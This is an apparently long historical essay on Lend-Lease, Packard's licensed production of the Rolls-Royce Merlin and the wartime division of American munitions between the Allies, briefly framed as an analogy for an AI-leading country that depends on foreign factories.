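# Lend-Lease and Allied reliance on American factories in the Second World War

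## What Lend-Lease was and how much it supplied

Lend-Lease was the American programme, under an act of 11 March 1941, that supplied Allied governments with war goods and services without immediate payment. Britain and the Soviet Union fought the Second World War partly with aircraft, tanks, trucks, ships, fuel and food from the United States, obtained through Lend-Lease and earlier cash purchases. Their experience bears on whether a country with the best technology but too few factories could rely on partners to build for it.

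The question also arises today with artificial intelligence (AI). In a hypothesised industrial explosion, AI and robots would build factories that build more robots and factories, so physical output would grow ever faster. The AI leader, the country whose firms or government have the most capable AI systems, might enter such a period without enough factories, robot makers or chip plants of its own. It would then have to depend on countries that had them.

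In September 1940 the British government sent the Tizard Mission, a party of scientists and officers, to the United States with some of its best military secrets. They included the cavity magnetron, which made radar far more effective, and details of Frank Whittle's jet engine. British industry was too busy with immediate war orders to exploit these inventions, so the mission looked for American factories that could. The Soviet Union had a large arms industry, but in 1941 the German army overran much of the region where it was located.

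### From neutrality to the Act of March 1941

The Neutrality Acts of 1935, 1936 and 1937 at first barred Americans from selling or carrying arms to any country at war, whether it had attacked or been attacked. In November 1939, two months after Germany invaded Poland, Congress replaced the ban with cash and carry, which let countries at war buy American arms if they paid cash and shipped them in non-American vessels. Britain had the ships, but its gold and dollars were limited. President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in the U.S. Government's *First Report Under the Act of March 11, 1941 (Lend-Lease Act)* (1941) that by the start of 1941 Britain's orders in America had reached the limit of the dollars it could expect to have.

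The Lend-Lease bill passed the House of Representatives by 260 votes to 165 and the Senate by 60 to 31. It let the President supply any country whose defence he deemed vital to that of the United States. He could have government departments make or buy "defense articles" for that country and then, in the words of the Act, "sell, transfer title to, exchange, lease, lend, or otherwise dispose of" them. The definition of a defense article, reprinted in the U.S. Government's *Twentieth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations*, covered weapons, the machinery and tools for making them, components, and any farm or industrial commodity for defence. The President could also have allied ships repaired and hand over plans and designs. In payment, he could accept money, goods, property or any other direct or indirect benefit that he found satisfactory.

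Congress kept some control. It had to approve the money for newly made goods, it set a $1.3 billion limit on transfers from stocks already paid for, and it required a report at least every ninety days. A recipient could not pass the goods to a third country without the President's consent.

More important than any of this for a country that meant to rely on American factories, a Lend-Lease order was legally an order of the American government, even when it met a British request. The U.S. Government's First Report stressed that the government kept control of the plants and of the goods until they were ready to hand over, and that it could keep the goods if its own defence needed them more. Britain's cash contracts had been its own, but its Lend-Lease requests depended on the President's judgement until delivery.

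The programme took in new countries as the war spread. The GI Roundtable's *How Shall Lend-Lease Accounts Be Settled?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for American soldiers, gives the dates on which the main recipients became eligible, and they fit into the wider course of events as follows:

- November 1939: Congress permits cash-and-carry sales.
- June 1940: France falls, and the American government releases surplus rifles, field guns and ammunition to Britain.
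- September 1940: Britain obtains fifty old American destroyers in exchange for bases.
- 11 March 1941: Roosevelt signs the Lend-Lease Act. Britain and Greece become eligible the same day.
- 6 May 1941: China becomes eligible.
- 7 November 1941: the Soviet Union becomes eligible, some four and a half months after the German invasion.
- 7 December 1941: Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and the United States enters the war.
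- March 1944: aid reaches its monthly peak of $1.6 billion, ahead of the Normandy landings.
- May 1945: Germany surrenders, and the United States ends most shipments to European Russia.
- August 1945: Japan surrenders, and the United States ends the programme.

### Who ran it

Roosevelt directed Lend-Lease himself for the first seven weeks. A small Division of Defense Aid Reports took over on 2 May 1941, and the Office of Lend-Lease Administration, under the steel executive Edward Stettinius, replaced it on 28 October. In September 1943 the Foreign Economic Administration under Leo Crowley absorbed that office, and two years later the State Department took over what remained of the programme. Throughout the war Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser on foreign policy, had more influence over Lend-Lease than his formal position implied.

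These agencies left most of the buying to other parts of the government. The War Department bought munitions, and the Navy Department bought warships and naval aircraft. The Maritime Commission bought merchant ships, the Department of Agriculture bought food, and the Treasury's procurement division bought metals, chemicals, cloth and other industrial goods. The War Department's *International Aid Statistics World War II* (1945) describes how they handled a request. An allied government told the central agency what it wanted and for what purpose. If the agency thought the request proper, it chose a department to meet it, and that department examined the request and recommended approving or rejecting it. Once the request was approved, the agency released the money and authorized the transfer of the goods.

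That procedure changed after Pearl Harbor, when Congress began to fund allied weapons through the budgets of the War and Navy Departments. The Army could then order tanks for its own forces and the allies together. The War Department noted that it usually decided who would get a particular tank only after the factory had finished it. This greatly simplified the bookkeeping. It also moved the important decision from ordering weapons to assigning them to particular forces.

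Lend-Lease supplied little at first. By 31 May 1941 the government had earmarked $4.3 billion of its first $7 billion for specific purposes but had transferred only $75 million of goods, $64 million of it from existing stocks or earlier appropriations. Most of what Britain received from America that spring came from cash orders it had placed in 1940. Stettinius (1943) reported a total of $9.6 billion to the end of February 1943, almost two years into the programme. More than three-quarters of all the aid supplied by July 1945 came after that date, and countries that had turned to American factories in 1941 got most of the benefit in 1943 and 1944.

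### The totals, and why they differ

Historians usually put Lend-Lease aid at $50.1 billion, or about 17 per cent of American war spending. The British Empire received $31.4 billion of it, the Soviet Union about $11 billion, France $3.2 billion and China $1.6 billion. The recipients in turn supplied American forces with goods and services worth $7.8 billion.

Other published totals differ from this one, and most are correct for what they count. They vary partly because they were compiled at different dates. The U.S. Government had counted $42.0 billion by the end of June 1945, which it put at 15 per cent of its war costs so far, and $46.0 billion three months later. The Treasury went on revising the accounts for years, and the White House's *Fortieth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1959) gives $50.2 billion, with about $31.6 billion for the British Empire and $11.05 billion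 for the Soviet Union. That total includes $1.3 billion that the Treasury never charged to any foreign government, and leaving it out gives $48.9 billion. More than half of the uncharged sum had paid for construction in the United States, and the rest covered administration, losses and miscellaneous items.

The gap between goods transferred and goods exported is larger. By July 1945 the United States had transferred goods worth $37.4 billion to its allies but recorded exports of only $31.4 billion. (By coincidence, the usual figure for aid to the British Empire is also $31.4 billion.) Watercraft account for about $2.5 billion of the difference, with $3.6 billion transferred and $1.1 billion exported. Other goods never left the country, such as the aircraft in which Chinese pilots trained.

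Export figures by country can also mislead, because the compilers sorted them by where ships unloaded rather than by who received the cargo. The $2.0 billion of exports listed for Egypt consisted mostly of goods for British troops. The $13.5 billion listed for the United Kingdom is well under half of what the British Empire received in total.

By July 1945 Congress had appropriated $30.7 billion to the President for Lend-Lease and had separately authorised the armed services and other departments to transfer up to about $36 billion of goods from their own budgets. Because the second figure was a ceiling, the sum of the two does not measure the aid supplied. The earliest reports also need care. In 1941 Time magazine complained that Roosevelt's first figures combined what Britain had bought with its own money and what Lend-Lease had paid for.

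### What the aid consisted of

By July 1945 the U.S. Government had counted $42.0 billion in Lend-Lease aid. Munitions, including ships, made up 49 per cent of this, industrial materials and products 21 per cent, food and other farm products 14 per cent, and fuel 5 per cent. The remaining 11 per cent, or $4.6 billion, was services. Of that, $3.3 billion was for hiring ships to carry the goods, and most of the rest was for repairs to allied vessels and for new factories and shipyards in the United States.

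About $3 billion of the $8.7 billion under the industrial heading was military equipment, such as radios, engineers' stores and medical supplies. The rest included machinery, tools, steel and other metals, which the Allies used to make their own weapons.

Lend-Lease placed a moderate burden on the United States. The U.S. Government's *Eighteenth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations*, which runs to December 1944, puts Lend-Lease munitions at about 14 per cent of American munitions output and sales to allies at another 2 per cent. American forces kept the other 84 per cent. Lend-Lease took a smaller share of American food production, 8 per cent in 1944.

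The mix of goods differed between the two main recipients. The War Department counted the following shipments from the United States through the end of 1945. Its British Empire column excludes Canada.

| Item | British Empire | Soviet Union | All recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 25,872 | 11,450 | 43,091 |
| Tanks | 27,777 | 7,158 | 37,958 |
| Trucks | 173,679 | 383,588 | 639,431 |
| Jeeps | 106,988 | 53,066 | 189,199 |

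The British Empire took almost three-quarters of the tanks and the Soviet Union 60 per cent of the trucks. These figures are more reliable as proportions than as exact counts, because they cover only what the War Department itself shipped from the United States, either straight to an ally or to an American commander overseas who was to pass it on. They omit naval aircraft and anything that commanders abroad handed over from the Army's own stocks. The Twentieth Report lists 7,000 tanks sent to the Soviet Union by June 1945, close to the War Department's figure. It also lists more than 14,450 aircraft sent there, about 3,000 more than the War Department does, and nearly all of the gap is in fighters. The War Department's narrower coverage may explain some of it. The report lists only 12,750 tanks sent to the United Kingdom, fewer than half of the Empire's total in the table, mainly because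 many tanks for British armies in the Middle East, Italy and Burma went straight there. Such shipments also inflate the export figure for Egypt.

### Reverse Lend-Lease

Recipients also gave American forces goods and services without charge, an arrangement known as reverse Lend-Lease or reciprocal aid. The British Empire provided $5.3 billion of the $5.6 billion given by April 1945. The largest items were fuel, airfields and barracks, and shipping. Two British liners, the *Queen Mary* and the *Queen Elizabeth*, carried more than a million American soldiers.

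The final $7.8 billion in aid that the Allies gave in return came to roughly one dollar for every six of the $50.1 billion the United States supplied. Some of the smaller partners came much closer to balance. By May 1945 New Zealand had provided $189 million, mostly in food for American troops in the Pacific, against $205 million of goods exported to it, although the second figure excludes shipping and other services. The Soviet Union had provided $2.1 million. It needed everything it made, and apart from some aircrews and merchant sailors there were hardly any Americans on its territory to supply. The dollar values also exclude technical knowledge the British shared, including radar, because the American government did not put a price on it.

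### Tons, and two measures of dependence

In wartime shipping figures, a "ton" can be a unit of volume or weight. The gross register ton, the usual unit for ships lost and built, is 100 cubic feet of a merchant ship's enclosed volume. The long ton, the usual unit for cargo, is a weight of 2,240 pounds, though some American tables also use a short ton of 2,000 pounds. In June 1941, Roosevelt announced that he was making 2 million gross tons of cargo ships and tankers available to Britain. That figure refers to the ships' enclosed volume, about 200 million cubic feet, not the weight of cargo they could carry.

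Two things help show how much a recipient depended on its supplier: the share of a supply that came from abroad, and how long the recipient would have needed to replace it. Tons and dollars do not show this dependence. Suppose a tank factory imports half its bolts and an alloy that makes up 2 per cent of each tank's cost. Local workshops could make the missing bolts within a month, but a plant to make the alloy would take two years to build, and the factory cannot make armour without the alloy. Losing the alloy would therefore do far more harm than losing the imported bolts, even though the alloy is a small part of the cost. The United States sent alloys on this reasoning, and the U.S. Government explained that they allowed its allies to use their own iron to make steel.

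Most wartime estimates express Lend-Lease as a share of a total. The GI Roundtable pamphlet, for instance, put it at only 10 per cent of British war equipment, which does not show how soon British factories could have made up the loss. The pamphlet also reports that 41 of every 100 tanks built in the United States between March 1941 and June 1944 went to allies under Lend-Lease. This second figure measures how much of its own output the United States gave up.

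## Packard builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin

The Merlin was a twelve-cylinder, liquid-cooled aircraft engine that Rolls-Royce first ran in 1933. It powered the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters of 1940 and later the Lancaster bomber. In September 1940 the British government ordered thousands of Merlins from the Packard Motor Car Company of Detroit, a maker of luxury cars. Packard was to build them under license, using Rolls-Royce's drawings.

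Britain's own Merlin factories could not meet the demand. Hall and Wrigley (1956), in *Studies of Overseas Supply*, a volume of the British official history, list aircraft among the weapons that Britain needed in almost unlimited numbers and so had to get both at home and abroad. After the retreat from Dunkirk, the government gave up the aim of self-sufficiency piece by piece. Because it could not count on American supplies, it still made as much as possible of nearly everything itself. An American factory would be out of reach of German bombers, and its engines could go straight into the aircraft Britain was buying in the United States.

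In June 1940 the US Army Air Corps also considered using Merlins instead of the American Allison engine in 1,258 fighters it was about to order.

### Chrysler and Ford decline

In *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin*, McCutcheon (2026) uses Air Corps letters and telegrams to reconstruct the search for a manufacturer. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau approached Chrysler first, on 20 May 1940. Chrysler's engineers examined a Merlin at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering centre in Ohio, and within three days the company replied that it could design a new engine sooner than it could produce the Merlin.

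Ford came closer to accepting. According to All-Aero's *Packard V-1650 / Merlin* (2025), Edsel Ford, the company's president, tentatively agreed to build 6,000 engines for Britain and 3,000 for the United States. On 24 June Colonel Oliver Echols of Wright Field complained that the Air Corps was negotiating "without the slightest idea as to what we are trying to buy". His officers did not know whether Ford meant to build all 9,000 engines or only the American 3,000. Ford estimated $23 million for tooling and $43.5 million for 3,000 engines, but it called these figures pure guesses and expected the government to pay whatever the work cost.

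The next day the Air Corps learned that Ford had refused to make engines for the British and that the American order alone was too small to justify starting production. Henry Ford, the company's founder and Edsel's father, said he would build engines for defence but not for Britain. All-Aero dates his statement to the beginning of July, but the Air Corps telegram reporting the refusal is from 25 June.

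American officials had wanted the deal, and after one industrialist stopped it they found a replacement almost at once. Packard's president, Max Gilman, had already offered to take on the work on 24 June. On 26 June George Mead, who handled aircraft for the government's defence advisory commission, told Edsel Ford to give Packard the drawings, the specifications and the sample engine. Gilman talked of spending $30 million on retooling, hiring 14,000 workers and making 840 engines a month within 15 months, according to Time's *Manufacturing Can Packard Do It*.

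### The contract of September 1940

Packard signed a contract with the British government on 3 September 1940, according to the typed label on the Detroit Public Library's photograph *Man signing contract between the British government and the Packard Motor Car*. The programme covered 9,000 Merlin XX engines. Britain initially ordered 6,000, the British engineering magazine Aircraft Production reported in *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943). The other 3,000 were intended for the Air Corps, which in August had money for only about 2,000 and an option on the rest.

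All-Aero values the order at $130 million, or about $14,400 an engine if that sum covered all 9,000. This is plausible, since Ford's earlier estimate worked out to $14,500 an engine before tooling. But the figure describes the order officials were trying to place that summer and may not match the price in the signed contract.

Britain was also prepared to pay for the new plant and its machine tools, despite its shortage of dollars. In the end, both governments owned equipment in the factory. The machine in the Detroit Public Library photograph *Worker adjusting equipment for production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines* carries a plate for each government.

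Rolls-Royce earned little from the American engines. According to McCutcheon, Mead understood that the United States could use the design without paying royalties, and he proposed to reimburse the company only for direct expenses such as parts, drawings and engineers' time. By 9 August 1940, Rolls-Royce's American office had charged the project $2,372. Britain also offered to pay for the factory and then had to buy the engines.

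### From British drawings to American engines

Packard started engineering work before it had a contract. Ford had supplied three photographic copies of the Rolls-Royce drawings, but Packard's workshops could not safely use them. British draughtsmen worked in first-angle projection, which places the view of a part's left side to the right of the front view. Americans worked in third-angle projection, which places that view on the left, and a machinist who confused the two could make a mirror image of the part. Packard stamped the British prints as preliminary and redrew the whole engine.

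Packard also restated the tolerances, the amounts by which a dimension may vary from the drawing. On a Packard drawing, a dimension could vary by a hundredth of an inch either way unless the draughtsman specified otherwise. The Livingston Post's *Packard and Rolls Royce join forces in the Arsenal of Democracy*, a local newspaper account, describes Rolls-Royce teams filing and bending parts until they fitted, and Packard tightening the tolerances of nearly all of some 14,000 parts. The Air Corps records confirm the redrawing but not that Packard tightened tolerances on that scale.

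Screw threads mattered because mechanics would have to repair the engines with parts from either country. The British Whitworth thread has an angle of 55 degrees and the American thread 60, so British and American nuts and bolts do not fit together properly. Packard first planned to keep Whitworth threads only on highly stressed parts. It later kept British threads throughout the engine, except on American accessories, and had to find special tools to make them. In *Spitfire/Hurricane etc and drop tanks*, a forum post, a former engine overhauler remembers that a supercharger from a British-built Merlin fit a Packard engine perfectly, as Packard had intended, though this is only one person's recollection.

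The accessories took up much of the negotiation. The Air Corps wanted standard American generators, pumps and propellers, while the British wanted engines that would also fit their own aircraft, so Packard designed adapters and altered drives to suit both. The two governments could not agree on the ignition. Air Corps officers said that adopting the British system would set them back ten years, and they expected American spark plugs to cost $1 each and British ones $5. The British replied that American ignition equipment would seriously complicate their supply of spares. Packard left the specification broad enough for each government to approve its own equipment.

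Rolls-Royce sent three engineers, T.B. Barrington, James Ellor and J.M. Reid, who reached Detroit by the start of August 1940. The British Purchasing Commission, which placed Britain's arms orders in the United States, was ready to accept their engineering recommendations, so Packard could settle many questions without waiting for London.

Packard tooled up for a two-piece cylinder block on their advice. Rolls-Royce had already tested this stronger design for more than 2,000 hours on the ground and 700 in the air, but had held off producing it in Britain to avoid disrupting wartime output. Packard was not yet making Merlins, so it could use the new block from the start.

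Packard relied on other firms for much of the equipment around the engine. Delco made magnetos to a British design, Bendix supplied carburettors and AC Spark Plug developed new plugs. Packard also planned 37 sound-insulated cells for testing production engines and three more for other tests.

### How long it took

In March 1941 the Air Corps listed what might delay production, as McCutcheon shows. Machine tools were arriving late, some of the original drawings had been wrong or out of date, and Packard was still building an organisation to make an unfamiliar product. The British also kept changing the design, with Packard receiving 900 changes in February alone. In April an Air Corps inspector recommended against putting any more foreign engines into American production where a comparable American design existed, even an experimental one.

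Packard's first engine ran for about six and a half minutes in May 1941 before it had to be shut down because its supercharger vanes were rubbing. The company demonstrated two completed engines at a ceremony on 2 August, and full production began in 1942, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Packard V-1650 Merlin*.

| Stage | Date | Time since the contract |
|---|---|---|
| British contract | 3 September 1940 | – |
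| First engine runs briefly | By 21 May 1941 | 8½ months |
| Public demonstration of two engines | 2 August 1941 | 11 months |
| Full production begins | 1942 | About 16 months or more |
| Planned peak of 40 engines a day | August 1942 | 23 months |

Packard claimed a much quicker start, forty weeks from blueprint to production, in the text of a commemorative album (Detroit Public Library, *Introduction for album commemorating production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engines*). Forty weeks after the contract was 10 June 1941, but the Air Corps expected production to start in August or September. The claim fits the first test engine, not regular deliveries. If Gilman's 15 months ran from the contract, his 840 engines a month would have been due around December 1941, eight months before the Air Corps expected the peak.

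Forty engines a day is roughly 1,000 a month, and Packard probably exceeded that rate. The museum credits the company with 54,714 engines. If Packard built nearly all of them between January 1942 and August 1945, it averaged more than 1,200 a month.

### Packard and Trafford Park

Ford's British company also built Merlins under licence, at Trafford Park near Manchester. Its record gives a rough test of what Britain gained by going abroad. Daily Kos' *The WW2 Shadow Factory system Ford built Merlin engine MOSI* (2012), a blog post, puts its output at 30,428 engines between June 1941 and March 1946. The Livingston Post gives 36,000. Neither is a strong source, but on either figure Packard built at least half as many again. (American totals of about 55,500 also include 797 engines from another firm, Continental.)

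Packard in Detroit and Ford's British factory at Trafford Park both produced their first Merlins in the middle of 1941, so Britain did not get engines any sooner by going to Detroit. Ford also redrew the Rolls-Royce blueprints to suit mass production, so some of Packard's redrawing would have been needed even at a British plant. By 1944 Trafford Park was making more than 400 engines a week, which shows that a new British plant could achieve high output too.

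Detroit added workers and factory space. Hall and Wrigley describe an acute shortage of manpower in Britain later in the war. Another British engine plant would have had to take people from other war work, while Packard could hire Americans. In return, Britain helped to create industrial capacity that it did not control. Hall and Wrigley judge that British orders for American machine tools, aircraft and tankers, and British spending to equip American munitions factories, did more than anything else to double American munitions output before Pearl Harbor.

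### The Mustang and the know-how

The American air force gained a better fighter from the arrangement. In 1940 the British Purchasing Commission had asked North American Aviation to build Curtiss P-40 fighters for Britain, and the company designed the Mustang instead. The first Mustangs had Allison engines, which lost too much power in the thin air at high altitude. Engines counter this with a supercharger, a compressor that forces more air into the cylinders. Rolls-Royce had developed a supercharger with two compressors in series, which maintained the Merlin's power at much greater heights.

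Ellor described the new supercharger to Wright Field in May 1941, and that summer the Air Corps pressed for full details. In 1937, Air Corps engineer Opie Chenoweth had judged an Allison with an exhaust-driven supercharger better than the Merlin at most altitudes. In September 1941, he found the two-stage Merlin ahead of any two-stage engine that Allison was developing. The Merlin gave 300 more horsepower at 13,000 feet and was already installed in aircraft, while Allison's engine was not due to be in an experimental aircraft for another eight and a half months.

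Rolls-Royce first flew a Merlin-engined Mustang in October 1942, and North American then put Packard-built Merlins into later models. According to the 1943 magazine article reprinted by the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, the two-stage engine raised the Mustang's ceiling by well over two miles. With extra fuel tanks, the new Mustangs could escort American bombers deep into Germany. Britain also used Packard engines in Lancasters and Canadian-built Mosquitoes, while the American air force put almost all of its own into Mustangs. Although the engine was a British design, the number of Mustangs Britain received depended on how the Allies divided American aircraft.

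Packard learned enough to improve the design. Rolls-Royce's two-stage supercharger made the engine seven inches longer, and Packard's redesigned drive cut the increase to three inches. In 1944 the American air force hired Packard to develop the Merlin and gas-turbine engines.

British technology could also reach Packard's competitors. In June 1941 Allison asked to borrow a Rolls-Royce boost control, the device that automatically limited the pressure of the air entering the engine. One Air Corps officer objected on ethical grounds. Another agreed that the loan was questionable, but recommended that ethics be "relegated to the background" and that Allison get the information as quickly as possible. Rolls-Royce also learned from tests at Packard, which suggested that the American Bendix carburettor was somewhat better than the British one. Ellor said his firm might want it for engines built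 in Britain.

### The Tizard Mission

The Tizard Mission arrived in the United States to offer British secrets in the same month that Packard signed its contract. Its leader, Sir Henry Tizard, had helped persuade Winston Churchill to share the cavity magnetron without conditions. The magnetron generated powerful radio pulses at a wavelength of about ten centimetres, so a radar small enough for a fighter could send out a narrow beam. Britain had 6,000 Merlins on order in return for its engine design, but it shared the magnetron only in the hope that American industry would produce radar Britain could use.

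Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the SCR-720 radar, which British night fighters carried as the AI Mark X. The Radiation Laboratory also designed the SCR-584 radar, which tracked aircraft automatically and directed anti-aircraft guns. British gunners used it against German flying bombs in 1944.

Hall and Wrigley describe scientific collaboration as far more of a two-way exchange than the supply of munitions, and cite radar, the jet engine and the atomic bomb to show how much Britain contributed. Britain got radar sets from American factories, and the United States got the magnetron, along with the engineers and factories to keep developing microwave radar for itself.

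## Dividing American weapons between the Allies

A few hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, officials in Washington stopped deliveries of war material to every Lend-Lease country. The order covered goods in depots, on the docks and on ships still in American harbours. American garrisons in the Pacific were desperately short of weapons, and an attack on the United States itself seemed possible.

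The stoppage was short. Within a day the American government released most goods that already had signed shipping papers, though it held back aircraft, 1,000-pound bombs and some ammunition. On 9 December it released ground weapons that American forces did not use, and it released most of the rest within days. British officials had feared losing 1,200 aircraft, but Hall and Wrigley report that Britain lost 579, along with 766 aircraft engines and 5 million rounds of heavy machine-gun ammunition. All the engines and ammunition and 379 of the aircraft came from Britain's own cash contracts, so paying in advance had not protected those orders.

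American officers already resented sharing weapons in 1940, when Roosevelt wanted to divide new heavy bombers equally with Britain. *Aid to Britain Versus Rearming of America*, part of the US Army's official history, quotes an Air Corps general who said his training school had "everything except planes." When General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, brought a chart showing how far deliveries lagged behind orders, Roosevelt apparently answered, "Don't let me see that chart again."

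The Americans who were most certain that their country would have to fight had done the most to limit Britain's share of American weapons, because they wanted American forces to be ready. After Pearl Harbor, the whole administration agreed with them.

### The Munitions Assignments Board

Churchill and Roosevelt met in Washington over the following weeks. The British proposed that finished weapons should go to whichever forces could use them best, regardless of who had made or ordered them. The American military chiefs agreed, and in January 1942 the two leaders declared that all British and American munitions formed a common pool.

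They found it harder to agree on who would divide the pool. Hall (1955) traces the argument in *North American Supply*, a companion to his book with Wrigley. Roosevelt suggested two boards, one in Washington under Harry Hopkins and one in London under Lord Beaverbrook, the British Minister of Supply. Neither would have answered to the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the new joint committee of American and British military leaders in Washington. Marshall insisted that the Combined Chiefs control the assignment of weapons, and Hopkins supported him. Churchill and Beaverbrook disliked Marshall's plan and accepted it only for a month's trial, but it lasted until the end of the war.

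The Washington board had three American officers, three British officers and Hopkins as its civilian chairman. It first met on 31 January, though its organisation was not complete until March. It assigned American production and distributed the bulk lots that the United States received from British and Canadian production. The London board, under Oliver Lyttelton, assigned British production and distributed the bulk lots that Washington had assigned to Britain. The London board's area included most of the Commonwealth, the European allies and Turkey, while the Washington board was responsible for China and Latin America. About forty claimants drew on the pool.

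### From bid to assignment

A British request for tank ammunition, for example, started as an estimate of expected needs, which the War Office in London sent to the US War Department so that it could plan production. From August 1942 the department put the needs it approved into its Army Supply Programme, which set out what American factories were to make in 1942 and 1943. British officials could find out how much of the foreign aid in the programme was for them, but in practice this was the most they could receive, and they might get less.

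When the ammunition was nearly ready, the War Office sent a bid to the British Army Staff in Washington, which passed it to the War Department. American officers compared it with the other bids for the same ammunition. The bid then went to the board's committee for ground weapons, where the British also had a member. The board approved the committee's decision or settled any disagreement. In May 1942 the committee handled 449 American products, and 228 of them were for the American army alone.

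Hall and Wrigley compare the process to an auction in which claimants bid on the strength of their need. For at least a year after Pearl Harbor, a successful bidder could count on its allotment for only one month, with provisional figures for two more. This made British production and shipping hard to plan. Hancock and Gowing (1949), in *British War Economy*, also note how short a period the board planned for in 1942. From the middle of that year, the War Department began to take back assigned goods that a recipient had not shipped within 45 days, although it later relaxed the rule.

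The board also had no agreed way to measure need. It could hardly rank claims by strategy while the Combined Chiefs were still arguing about where to fight. It had been asking for guidance since February 1942 and received a little in July, when Roosevelt and Churchill decided to invade North Africa. It did not receive enough for longer-term planning until after their Casablanca conference in January 1943.

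### Tanks for Egypt

On 21 June 1942 German and Italian forces captured Tobruk, a port in Libya, while Churchill was visiting Roosevelt in Washington. The British Eighth Army had lost almost all its tanks. According to Defense Media Network, Roosevelt asked how he could help, and Churchill requested as many Sherman tanks as the Americans could spare.

Marshall offered to send the whole US 2nd Armored Division, but this would have taken longer than sending weapons alone. Hall adds that it would have reduced the build-up of American forces in Britain too much. Marshall instead took 300 Shermans and 100 self-propelled guns from two of his armoured divisions.

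The American army needed these tanks too. In March, Marshall had told the Combined Chiefs that most of the thirty American divisions formed more than a year earlier had only half their equipment. But he also expected to be able to send and maintain only about fourteen divisions overseas in 1942, so the tanks could reach a battle sooner with British crews.

A submarine sank the *Fairport*, one of the ships in the convoy, on 16 July. The *Seatrain Texas* left New York alone on 29 July with 250 replacement tanks, according to *Daring Voyage of SS Seatrain Texas, Code Name*, which notes that some sources give the number as 300. The Eighth Army used Shermans at El Alamein that October.

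### The aircraft agreement of June 1942

Britain had done much worse over aircraft earlier the same month. In January the heads of the two air forces, General Henry Arnold and Sir Charles Portal, had agreed on how to divide American aircraft for the year. The Royal Air Force was to receive 3,800 combat aircraft in the first five months, but it got 2,478.

American demand at first caused little of the shortfall in aircraft deliveries to Britain. Of the 117 Boston light bombers promised for the first quarter, all but five went to the Soviet Union. The manufacturer had not started making the 73 Bermuda bombers also due, and British inspectors rejected 57 of 60 Lightning fighters.

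By May, however, American pilots were waiting for aircraft, and Hopkins warned the British that public opinion was turning against sending aircraft abroad. On 20 May Roosevelt told Churchill that he wanted American crews to fly American-made aircraft wherever possible. Churchill accepted the principle, saying that Britain could not claim "undue priority in the ranks of honour", but warned that the RAF would have a hundred fewer squadrons in action by the spring of 1943 than it had planned. He put the loss at 5,000 aircraft, while Hopkins had put it at 2,000.

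Roosevelt accepted a revised agreement on 13 June, eight days before Tobruk fell. Hall and Wrigley report that it reduced Britain's allotment for June to November from 5,750 combat aircraft to 2,700. Hall writes that the allotments of light bombers and fighters were to remain unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with such a large cut, because heavy and medium bombers had made up only a small part of earlier British allotments.

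In return, the United States was to station 43 groups of its own bombers and fighters in Britain, the Middle East and India. If they had all arrived on time, the Allies together would have lost little strength. But by September Britain was 576 light bombers short of even its reduced allotment, and the Americans had abandoned a plan to base four fighter groups in the Middle East.

The agreement also cut Britain's transport aircraft from 850 to 50. Britain had left transport production to the United States so that its own factories could concentrate on fighters and heavy bombers. It now badly needed transports in India but had no large production of its own.

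Similar reasoning led to opposite decisions on tanks and aircraft. In the summer of 1942 the United States could get its airmen into action much faster than its armoured divisions, so Britain had a much stronger claim to the tanks than to the aircraft.

### The Soviet Union and Canada

The Soviet Union did not have to compete in this way for most of its supplies. Its supply protocols set fixed quantities for a definite period, and its allies gave these first claim on production. Other claimants competed for what remained, as Britain found when it lost its Bostons. The Soviet Union also kept its own weapons out of the common pool.

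Canada was the only other ally with a substantial surplus of weapons in 1942. British officials wanted to include it in the London pool, but the Canadians had close production ties with the United States and preferred Washington. With British support, they asked for a seat on the Washington board. The board refused because it feared that a larger membership would slow its work and that other countries would ask to join.

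Canada had no vote on the assignment of American weapons, but it kept control of its own through an assignments board it set up in Ottawa in November 1942. One of the board's committees met in Washington every month, just before the American committee for ground weapons, so that the two could coordinate. Most of Canada's assignments still went to the London board.

### What Britain got from the pool

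In September 1941 American and British officials had provisionally agreed how much of the expected American output Britain would receive between October 1941 and June 1942. Hall and Wrigley compare those figures with the actual assignments:

| Item | Provisional allotment | Actual assignment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium tanks | 1,406 | 2,780 | +98% |
| Light tanks | 1,800 | 676 | −62% |
| .30-inch ammunition (million rounds) | 242 | 607 | +151% |
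| Light bombers | 2,710 | 1,248 | −54% |
| Fighters | 3,611 | 2,046 | −43% |
| All combat and naval reconnaissance aircraft | 7,534 | 4,031 | −46% |

The British Army gained more than it lost, because American production of most ground weapons grew much faster than anyone had forecast. Aircraft production fell slightly below the forecast, and American squadrons took a larger share of it. The board was only partly responsible for these results, since it did not exist for the first three months.

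Its British members objected to committee decisions more often in the second half of 1942, when American troops were fighting in the Solomon Islands and Tunisia, and more of their appeals failed. American output was rising rapidly, but Britain received slightly fewer combat aircraft and medium tanks than in the first half of the year. Its supply of tank and anti-tank ammunition also fell.

British officials disagreed about how well the year had gone. Lyttelton returned from Washington with a gloomy report that stressed the broken aircraft agreements. But in January 1943 the head of the British Army Staff said that a reasonable claim usually succeeded if Britain could show an operational need. Both views fit the figures, since the army had done better than the air force.

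Deliveries could still grow in the long run when shares fell. Britain received fewer than 3,500 American tanks in the nine months to June 1942 and got most of its wartime American tanks later. American deliveries of aircraft propellers rose from 3,649 in 1940–41 to 30,454 in 1944, when they met about two-fifths of British needs. The Commonwealth received nearly 30,000 Packard Merlin engines over the war, more than half of Packard's output.

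American factories even kept making some weapons that only British forces wanted. In 1944 more than a third of the armoured vehicles they built other than tanks were Universal carriers, small tracked vehicles that the American army did not use.

Britain had less success when its needs competed with American ones. It asked for 100 million rounds of Sten gun ammunition a month in 1942 and 1943, and the Americans offered 35 million, although their factories had once made about 57 million in a month. Raw materials were scarce, and the War Department would not reduce production of its own ammunition to make more for Britain. Britain's seats on the board helped it get weapons that American forces could spare or could not yet use, but seldom weapons that those forces wanted immediately.

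## Merchant ships lost and built in the Atlantic

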